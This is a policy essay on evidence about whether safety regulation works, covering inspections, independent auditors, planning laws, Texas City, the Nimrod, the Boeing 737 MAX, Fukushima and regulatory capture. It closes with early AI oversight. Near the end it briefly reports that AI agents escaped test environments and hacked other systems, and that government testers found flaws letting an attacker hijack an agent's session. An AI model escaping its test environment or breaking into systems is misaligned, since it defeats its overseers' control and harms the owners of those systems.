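Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not selected. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals ran from about 2% to 18% for injuries and from 8% to 51% for costs, so inspections probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The study found no sign that inspections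 reduced companies' sales or employment.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using the injury logs that employers keep for the regulator. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that they did this because an inspector who finds gaps in a log makes the company fill them, so a visit can raise the number of recorded injuries while the real number falls. After OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. In California, the fall in claims lasted for at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

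Levine compared the study to a clinical trial, which was a slight overstatement. His team did not have the list from which California had drawn the names, so they built the control group themselves by matching companies on industry, region and size. The Department of Labor's review therefore classed the study as non-experimental and rated its evidence "moderate", though it accepted that the two groups had similar injury records beforehand.

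OSHA's federal Site-Specific Targeting programme sent warning letters to workplaces with high injury rates and inspected some of them. In 2011, evaluators randomly assigned 2,520 worksites to receive a letter, a letter and an inspection, or neither. *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* (Peto, Hoesly and colleagues, 2016) found no statistically significant effect on injuries or later violations.

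The trial was too imprecise to contradict the Californian result. For inspections, it could rule out only a fall in the injury rate of more than 40%, so it would very probably have missed a real fall of 9%. Peto and colleagues wrote that they could neither confirm nor refute the earlier research.

OSHA had for years used lotteries within the same programme to choose sites for inspection, and the researchers behind the Californian study drew on these lotteries for a much larger sample. According to Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, 13,251 establishments entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. In the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, being chosen for inspection cut serious injuries by 3% over about four years. OSHA inspected only about 80% of the chosen sites, so the effect of an actual inspection was 3% ÷ 0.8, or roughly 4%. The result narrowly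 missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

The published article, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), reports a larger reduction of 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries per inspection over five years. Part of the difference is probably that within three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the sites that lost the lottery, which the simpler analysis doesn't adjust for. The 9% may well be closer to the effect of one inspection, but the 4% deserves extra trust because the researchers fixed the method before seeing the results. Even the lower figure makes inspection look cheap. It amounts to 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection, and each inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, so the agency spent about $4,250 per serious injury prevented, not counting what employers spent on repairs.

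*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put a site on OSHA's priority list. Inspections cut the rate of injuries that led to absence, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20%, but only in the first year, and other measures of injury did not change. The studies differ on how large the benefit is and how long it lasts. A reasonable reading is that everyday injuries fall by between 4% and 10%.

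### Where inspectors go, and who hears about it

OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024), so it matters a great deal which ones they choose. *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, the paper that reports this figure, estimates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections if it had chosen sites using statistical predictions of where a visit would do the most good, instead of past injury rates.

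An experiment in India also found that choosing the right sites mattered more than making more visits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, worked with an environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials chose themselves. When officials chose, they inspected half the plants less than once a year and the ones they expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times. The researchers' model implies that each inspection the officials chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one. Discretion was worth having in this case even though the officials had poor information about pollution, but it can also let officials favour their friends.

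Publicity can influence companies that inspectors never visit. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about companies whose penalties exceeded a cutoff of about $40,000, as two of its regions already did. A company with a $41,000 penalty had probably behaved much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but only the first was likely to appear in the local newspaper. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this difference in publicity to study how other employers responded to the press releases.

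*Regulation by shaming* (2020), a research summary from the American Economic Association, reports that after a regulator issued a press release about violations at one workplace, similar workplaces within about five kilometres had 73% fewer violations. A single release deterred as many violations as 210 inspections. Employers up to 50 kilometres away also improved, though by less. But there was no improvement in areas where trade unions were weak. The most likely explanation is that bad publicity helps workers bargain for safer conditions, so a regulator that publishes its findings still depends on workers having enough power to use them.

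### Auditors who work for the regulator

Some governments rely on private auditors because they have too few inspectors. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants that could pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit, and for a long time each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The safeguards looked strict. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years and could decertify dishonest ones, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

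*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement at 473 plants. About half the plants had auditors who were assigned at random and paid a flat fee from a central fund. Independent engineers made surprise visits to repeat a fifth of these auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

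Under the old arrangement, many audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%, according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost 40,000 rupees to do properly, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met a standard. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

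The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28% according to the summary, and the dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most. Gujarat adopted the reform in January 2015.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. The regulator's powers probably mattered too. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to almost 10% of the plants, so an honest report could have serious consequences for an owner.

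The AI companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 will presumably choose and pay them, as the plants in Gujarat once did. Changing who pays would be fairly simple. Copying the surprise checks would be harder, because a second engineer can repeat a dust measurement in an afternoon, but nobody has an equally clear way to measure whether a model is safe.

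### Laws that require a plan

Inspectors and auditors can enforce almost any kind of rule. Most of the evidence on laws that require companies to write their own plans concerns toxic pollution, which American plants must report each year.

Massachusetts passed one of the first of these laws in 1989. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, trace it to a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn, where many residents blamed toxic waste. Campaigners seemed likely to win a ban on many chemicals, so industry negotiated a duty to plan instead. A state-authorised planner must certify each plan.

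Fourteen states eventually adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared plants in those states with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 plants. Plants required to plan reduced their toxic releases by more and were more likely to change their production methods to create less waste.

Her result contrasts with findings on the voluntary Responsible Care programme, which seems to have raised pollution. Legal force may explain the difference, but the two sets of studies cover different companies and periods, and the states that passed planning laws may also have been putting other pressure on polluters.

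In *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, Bui (2010) studied a wider range of state programmes, including free technical advice, grants and awards. Bui followed 7,157 plants from 1988 to 2003 and found that average releases fell by about 12% after a state adopted a programme. The fall was 24% in early-adopting states and 5% in late adopters. Technical advice and education worked best. Penalties for failing to report releases made little difference, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor for themselves.

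All these figures come from the companies' own reports, which can overstate the fall in pollution. A Massachusetts plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a set amount. If its use drops from just above that amount to just below, its reported pollution falls to zero although its real pollution has barely changed. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) describes an analysis that attributes up to 40% of the state's reported decline to this effect. If reported releases had halved, for example, as many as 20 of those 50 percentage points would reflect plants no longer having to report, leaving a smaller but real improvement.

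The benefit of regulation may also fade over time. The Transportation Research Board's committee on high-hazard industries concluded that laws requiring companies to plan for safety had reduced risks in some settings, but that for at least some companies the planning later became mere paperwork. Managers fix the easy problems first and then find it harder to keep looking for others. Some people in the offshore oil industry call the result "pencil-whipping", which means writing long documents that have little to do with the work.

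More specific rules have a mixed record too. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard* examined limits on toxic air pollution that the EPA based on particular control technologies. Pulp and paper mills cut their emissions, though by less than the EPA had predicted. Oil refineries, drug manufacturers and makers of wooden furniture achieved little or no extra reduction.

### Fewer accidents, but compared with what?

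A plant pollutes continuously and can reduce its pollution a little each year. Explosions and toxic leaks are much rarer, so it is harder to tell whether a law has prevented any.

The EPA's rule on chemical accidents requires covered sites to report their serious accidents. The agency counted about 150 a year between 2004 and 2013 (about 1,500 in total) and 98 a year between 2016 and 2020 (488 in total). The annual number fell by about a third, much more than the modest decline in the number of covered sites could explain. This fall is encouraging, but the rule had already applied for several years when the first period began, and there was no similar group of American sites exempt from the rule for comparison. Better equipment or the closure of old plants could have produced some of the improvement.

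Companies can also avoid regulation, and so drop out of the statistics, without becoming safer. The Transportation Research Board's committee cites a study in which some small companies moved chemicals off site to get below the amount at which the rule applied. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe storage, so the rule increased the danger while the number of regulated sites fell.

The British offshore oil and gas industry seems to offer a clearer comparison. The Piper Alpha platform burned after about 20 years of production in British waters. Since safety cases became compulsory in 1992, no fire or explosion on a British platform has killed nearly as many people as that fire did.

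This record is weak evidence that the law worked. Suppose the true rate of such disasters was one in 20 years and the new law changed nothing. The chance of 34 years without a disaster would be e^(−34/20), or about 18%. That chance falls to 5% only after 60 years. But a law that halved the rate would have only a 22% chance of producing 60 years without a disaster, so even a very good law would usually fail this test. The starting rate is also a guess from a single disaster, and the reform came just after it, which makes almost any reform look effective. The committee's report called the effectiveness of such rules "inherently difficult to assess" when the failures they target are rare.

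Oil and gas leaks are a better measure of safety than explosions because they happen more often and can cause explosions. The number of more serious leaks reported to the HSE roughly halved between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. Production fell by more than half over the same period, which would tend to reduce leaks, but many platforms were also getting old, which would tend to increase them. The figures are consistent with a benefit from safety cases but are not enough to establish one.

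Comparing countries also leaves it unclear whether regulation reduces accidents, because serious blowouts have happened under different kinds of rules. The Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 people, when the United States relied mainly on detailed technical rules for offshore safety. The Montara well blew out off Australia in 2009, when Australia required safety cases for offshore installations. Most drilling contractors also work in several countries at once. As the committee points out, when the United States began to require safety management systems offshore, a company based in Britain might already have had one for years.

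### Why injury rates can mislead

Because disasters are rare, companies and regulators are tempted to judge safety by ordinary injuries, which they can count every month. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, showed how badly this can mislead them.

On 23 March 2005, nearly nine months before Buncefield, operators restarting a unit that made ingredients for petrol overfilled a tower about 170 feet (52 metres) tall. Its gauge covered only the bottom few feet and wrongly showed the level falling as the tower filled. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. Hot liquid poured out of a vent stack and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. All the dead were in or near temporary office trailers that the company had put close to the unit.

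The CSB, which investigated the explosion, noted that the refinery's injury rate had fallen to the lowest level in the site's history in 2004, about a third of the industry average. Three workers died in accidents at the refinery that year.

At the CSB's request, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, to examine its five American refineries. In its 2007 report, the panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases. It found that BP had taken improving injury rates as a sign that its process safety was acceptable. BP's audits had mostly checked whether the legally required management systems existed and, as at Buncefield, did not establish whether they worked.

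Preventing falls does not fix faulty equipment, such as a broken gauge, that could cause a major accident. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, managers were visiting the rig partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work.

For the same reason, the inspection studies cannot show that inspectors prevent disasters. They show that an inspection can change how a company behaves, which is a necessary first step. But an inspector who checks machine guards and walkways may never examine the chemical processes. OSHA's Process Safety Management standard had applied to Texas City since 1992, yet the CSB found that in the ten years before the explosion OSHA had carried out only nine planned, comprehensive inspections under that standard nationwide, and none at a refinery. Because officials had hardly enforced the standard, the explosion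 is poor evidence that it fails when enforced.

Like Total, BP could afford to pay heavy fines afterwards, but they did not solve the problem quickly. OSHA fined BP more than $21 million in 2005, then a record. In 2009 it proposed another $87 million, largely because it said BP had not made the improvements it had agreed to. BP disputed this and later settled for less.

### The Nimrod safety case

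If accident figures can't show whether a company has controlled its worst hazards, a regulator can examine the company's safety case. But a company can write a safety case without anyone having thought about the danger.

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005.

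The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review of the accident, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his 2009 report. Nearly everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed. BAE Systems left over 40% of the hazards "open" and over 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. Neither QinetiQ, the company that was supposed to check the work independently, nor the ministry's own team examined it properly.

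Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found the fire hazard and prevented the accident. The safety case that was produced may have made things worse, because it gave people who might have worried about an old aircraft a reason not to. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have people who knew the equipment write them. He suggested calling them "risk cases" so that the writers would begin by looking for danger.

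The Ministry of Defence owned and operated the Nimrod aircraft and also approved their safety case, whereas a company running a British oil platform has to persuade the HSE, which gains nothing from letting the platform operate. The Nimrod is therefore a warning about safety cases that no outsider examines, and a weaker argument against the offshore system. However, an HSE assessor also works largely from documents the company wrote and could miss what they omit.

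### The first investigations of AI companies

There is no record of AI accidents from before and after regulation to compare. So far there have been only a handful of attempts to use legal powers over AI, most of them within the past year.

California appears to have imposed no public penalties under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. This may be because large developers are following their published frameworks, or equally because the Attorney General, who has no routine inspectors for this work, does not know whether they are.

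The European Union has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. It can also fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which is far more than SB 53's $1 million per violation and much more likely to affect a decision about when to release a model.

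The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The cases could depend on whether the AI Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing, as some lawyers argue, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*. If they are right, the Act would not cover a model's behaviour during tests meant to show whether it is dangerous.

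In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is relying on a much older law against unfair and deceptive business practices. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had confirmed demanding documents from both companies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC also wanted testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency has not yet accused either company of anything. The FTC has long penalised companies for breaking promises in their privacy policies. It could in principle treat published safety policies the same way, which would give some legal force to voluntary promises that SB 53 does not cover.

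These investigations show that authorities will ask questions after an incident becomes public. They cannot yet show that the law has made any model safer. BP's record after Texas City suggests that a large fine would not show this either. Better evidence would be companies acting differently before an incident, such as delaying a release because a test went badly. The documents that investigators collect could reveal such decisions, if the authorities publish enough of them.

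Measuring the effect of AI laws will be difficult even after several years. Bennear could compare plants in states with and without planning laws. An AI developer, though, usually trains one model and sells it almost everywhere, so a law in California or Europe may change the product for people elsewhere, leaving no unaffected group to compare. Researchers could instead compare developers just above and just below a legal threshold, as Li and Singleton did with injury rates. But Li and Singleton had data on tens of thousands of workplaces, and very few frontier developers can have revenues close to the $500 million at which SB 53's main duties begin.

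## Do regulators stay competent and independent?

An inspection can prevent an accident only if the inspector recognises a serious fault and is willing to act on it. A company's engineers may work on one design for years, while an official judges many designs and learns about most of them from the companies. Economists call this gap in knowledge an *information asymmetry*.

Officials can also lose the will to act through *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. Suppose weakening a rule would save one company $100 million and cost each of 100 million passengers $2 in added risk. The public would lose twice what the company gained, but only the company would have enough at stake to send lawyers to every meeting. Some officials also hope for a job in the industry. Others spend so much time with its managers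 that they start to see problems as the managers do, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls *cultural capture*.

A regulator that lacks expertise has to get it from the industry, which can make the regulator less independent. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent example.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new fuel-efficient Airbus. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose back down without any command from the pilots. The aircraft had two *angle-of-attack sensors*, vanes that measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. MCAS used only one at a time, so a single bad reading could trigger it.

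Boeing had a financial reason to make the software look unimportant. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA made existing 737 pilots train for the MAX in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy another 191, so the promise could have cost Boeing $391 million.

The fullest account of what followed is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month inquiry. In 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might lead to more certification work and training. FAA guidance assumes that pilots will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had already taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS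 activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents. The inquiry found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, and no rule required Boeing to do so.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. Even Boeing's chief project engineer, who approved the change, told the inquiry he had not known that MCAS used a single sensor or could activate repeatedly. The FAA would have had to question more junior Boeing employees to learn those details.

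### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

Boeing's *authorised representatives* were best placed to tell the FAA. Boeing pays these employees, but the FAA permits them to check on its behalf that a design meets the rules. The FAA meant to delegate routine, low-risk work to them and keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). According to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*, the delegated tasks included the plans for the flight controls and stabiliser, which covered MCAS. The FAA relied partly on Boeing's description of the aircraft to decide which tasks to keep, so Boeing made close FAA scrutiny of MCAS less likely by presenting it as a minor addition.

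At least four representatives knew about the pilot's slow response in the simulator, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA. One asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could set off MCAS. Another raised similar concerns inside Boeing after a test flight in 2016, but colleagues dismissed the concerns. In a Boeing survey that year, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Many representatives evidently saw the conflict in their position, but they had no duty to pass on what they knew.

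### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia gave a false reading, and MCAS pushed the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. The captain's maintenance report did not mention that they had done this. The next day, a different crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

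The FAA reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabiliser but let the aircraft keep flying. That December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 another sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines flight out of Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times and the aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

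The House inquiry blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, as well as "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it attributed to regulatory capture. Besides the problems with MCAS, it found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing on the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In an internal FAA survey in 2020, 56% of staff in the aircraft certification service said outsiders had too much influence on the agency.

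One party's staff wrote the House report, but other evidence supports its main point. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General concluded in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA had still significantly misunderstood MCAS. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, and a jury later acquitted him.

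The case is stronger evidence that the FAA was ignorant than that it was captured, because officials who did not know about the redesign could not have chosen to overlook it. After the first crash, however, the FAA itself estimated that there would be 15 more, so ignorance is a much weaker excuse for leaving the aircraft in service.

### The case for delegation

No regulator can employ a leading expert on every part of an airliner. The FAA has relied on company employees to help certify aircraft for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do much the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. In March 2019, the FAA's acting head told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all of this work itself.

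Delegation also has a strong record. Deaths per passenger on American commercial flights fell by 95% over the 20 years before the first MAX crash, when manufacturers were already doing most of the checking. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in 2020 that the certification system was effective overall, but recommended improvements. Hiring 10,000 officials might have made things worse, because many would have come from Boeing and the rest would have known less than the people they replaced.

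These are good reasons to delegate most of the work, but they do not justify letting the company's description determine what the regulator examines. In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without the pilot. The Act also gave the FAA a say in who serves as a company representative and allowed penalties for managers who interfere with those representatives. Before delegating a decision on a critical design feature, the FAA must also check the company's assumptions about how pilots will react.

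### Boeing in 2025 and 2026

The law dealt mainly with design, but Boeing's next serious failure was in the factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX over Oregon because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, admitted that the agency had been too hands-off and had relied too much on checking paperwork. The agency put more inspectors in the factories and limited production to 38 of the aircraft a month. In November 2025 a federal judge dismissed the criminal case over the MAX at the government's request, after Boeing agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion.

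The FAA has since been returning work to Boeing. It had taken over the final checks on each new MAX in 2019 and on each new 787 in 2022. Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, reports that from September 2025 FAA and Boeing inspectors alternated weeks doing these checks and reached similar findings. In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume all the checks. By then the monthly limit on production had risen to 47.

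The FAA tested Boeing's inspectors against its own before trusting them, which few regulators do. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, argued that his staff could now look for defects earlier in production. But Boeing knew about the comparison, so its inspectors may have been unusually careful. The final check also confirms only that a finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS was part of the approved design, so this check would not have caught it.

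Some design changes are still pending. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the FAA certified the largest version of the aircraft on 20 October 2026, which triggered new safety requirements for the whole MAX fleet. Under a 2022 law, airlines have three years from that date to fit a system that calculates the angle of attack independently of the two vanes. In 2013, a Boeing engineer asked for a similar backup for airspeed, but managers rejected it, partly because of the cost.

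### Fukushima

The FAA's staff did not know enough about MCAS, whereas Japan's nuclear regulators had the warnings they needed and did not act on them. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded most of the backup generators and electrical equipment. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted.

Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa to investigate the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. In its 2012 report, the commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). Since 2006, both TEPCO and the main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, had known that a tsunami reaching the level of the plant could cut off all its power. The agency knew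 that TEPCO had done nothing about this risk but did not specifically order it to act. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, while the plant's defences were designed for less than 6. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the calculation method and did not build protection against such a wave. TEPCO reported the figure to the agency four days before the disaster.

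The regulators also resisted planning for a long power failure. In the early 1990s a second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, decided that power companies did not need to prepare their plants for one. It then asked the companies to write the justification. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required nuclear operators to prepare for losing large areas of a plant. American officials told the Japanese agency about the measures, but it did not pass them on to TEPCO. Kurokawa's commission thought the measures might have prevented the accident.

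The companies' trade association lobbied against rules that could force plants to close or help opponents in court. Regulators also feared such rules, because admitting that a plant needed a new protection might suggest that it had been unsafe all along. The regulatory agency also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its staff rotated through the ministry's other departments, so few stayed long enough to become experts. Retired officials often took jobs with power companies, and the former head of the ministry's energy agency became an adviser to TEPCO two months before the accident.

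Japanese courts have been more cautious than the commission about what better regulation could have achieved. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that the state was not liable to evacuees. The real tsunami was larger than the predicted one and came from a different direction, so a sea wall designed for the predicted one might not have stopped it. But watertight rooms or generators on higher ground could have protected the plant even if the wall had failed. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but stood about four metres higher and shut down safely. Its owner, a different company with the same captured regulator, had chosen the higher site decades earlier.

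### Faster approvals at the NRC

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has come under pressure from the president as well as industry. On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and to decide each application for a new reactor within 18 months. The order also required it to reconsider its assumption that any dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and to create a faster route for designs that the Defense or Energy Department had tested. The order called for staff cuts in some areas but allowed more staff for licensing.

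Less than a month later Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause. Hanson said the dismissal violated the law and long-standing practice for independent agencies. An earlier order, issued in February 2025, required such agencies to send their important rules to the White House for review.

Supporters think the NRC is too cautious. According to the order, only two reactors the agency has authorised since 1978 have entered commercial operation. Applicants pay by the hour for its reviews, so a small company can run out of money before it gets a decision. A deadline would make officials focus on the largest risks and stop asking questions whose answers could not change the decision.

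Former regulators mostly accept that the NRC could work faster, but they object to political control. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired the agency from 2012 to 2014 and had studied Fukushima closely, warned that a regulator that is not independent of politicians and industry risks an accident. A commissioner whom the president can dismiss at any time may hesitate to refuse a permit for a reactor the president wants built. Critics also worry that experienced staff will leave, and that people who doubt the agency's independence will not trust it or the new reactors.

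The NRC now reviews reactors faster. In December 2025, its staff finished the safety review for TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. However, it had also approved a small NuScale reactor design ahead of schedule in May 2025, after a review that began two years before the order, so some of the improvement was already under way. AI may also be helping. Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*, reports that the agency's chief data officer credits it with shortening reviews. It isn't yet clear from the dates alone whether these reviews were as thorough as slower ones. The agency's independence won't really be tested until officials think they should refuse an application.

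### Which remedies work?

Governments have tried six main ways to keep regulators competent and independent.

| Remedy | Example | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident inspectors | NRC staff at nuclear plants | Seeing daily work directly | Inspectors may grow close to the staff |
| Continuous supervision | Federal Reserve teams for large banks | Understanding a complex company as it changes | Officials may see a problem and not act |
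| Separating promotion from regulation | Break-up of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 | Removing a conflict of duties | Political pressure can continue informally |
| Industry fees | NRC charges to plant owners | Paying for enough staff | Income depends on the industry's size |
| Higher technical pay | Special pay powers for the NRC under a 2024 law | Recruiting experts | Companies can usually still pay more |
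| Limits on changing sides | Waiting periods before officials join a company | Reducing the temptation to please a future employer | Experts may refuse to join the regulator |

Under *continuous supervision*, officials can demand almost any document, attend meetings and question staff throughout the year instead of waiting for a new product or a scheduled visit. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full time on each of the eight largest American bank groups. They read daily and weekly reports, then investigated selected subjects in depth. Companies find it harder to prepare for this kind of supervision because they cannot predict the questions. It also suits dangers that develop between product launches, but regulators can afford it for only a small number of companies.

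Regulators can know about a problem and still not act firmly enough. Federal Reserve supervisors had found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses before it collapsed in March 2023, and 31 of their findings were still open when it failed. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that they had not acted forcefully enough. The NRC also delayed action at Davis-Besse, the Ohio nuclear plant where acid ate into the reactor lid. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by 31 December, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision.

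Separating promotion from regulation is worth doing, but the FAA's history suggests that it is not enough. Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the agency's formal duties in 1996, but two decades later FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers. After Fukushima, Japan went further by moving nuclear regulation to a new authority outside the ministry that promotes nuclear power and restricting staff from returning to that ministry.

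The evidence on regulators who leave for industry jobs is more mixed than critics of the "revolving door" assume. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined law firms defending companies against the agency had generally pursued their cases harder, perhaps to show their skill. The effect did not hold for lawyers based in Washington. It may also not apply to engineers, because future employers can notice a hard-fought case more easily than a good safety inspection.

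Peter Wills, who has made the most detailed case for supervising AI developers continuously, recommends moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait several years before working for a company they supervised, and having other organisations review their work. He also recommends comparing all the companies on a single subject, such as security, which makes it easier to notice when one team of supervisors has become too lenient.

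### How strong are the AI regulators?

The three best-known government bodies for frontier AI are young, and only one of them is a regulator in the full sense.

| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | European Commission | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
| Resources | More than 125 staff in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year in 2025 | Up to $10 million from Congress for its predecessor in 2024 |
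| Access to models | Legal power to demand it for models on the European market | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Power over releases | The Commission can restrict a model's sale | None | No general power |

Only part of the EU AI Office's staff works on the most capable models. The British institute has much more technical expertise but no legal powers, and the American centre has had far less money than its work seems to need. Even so, the American centre's small team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 that OpenAI had missed. An attacker could combine them with a third weakness to take over a user's session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

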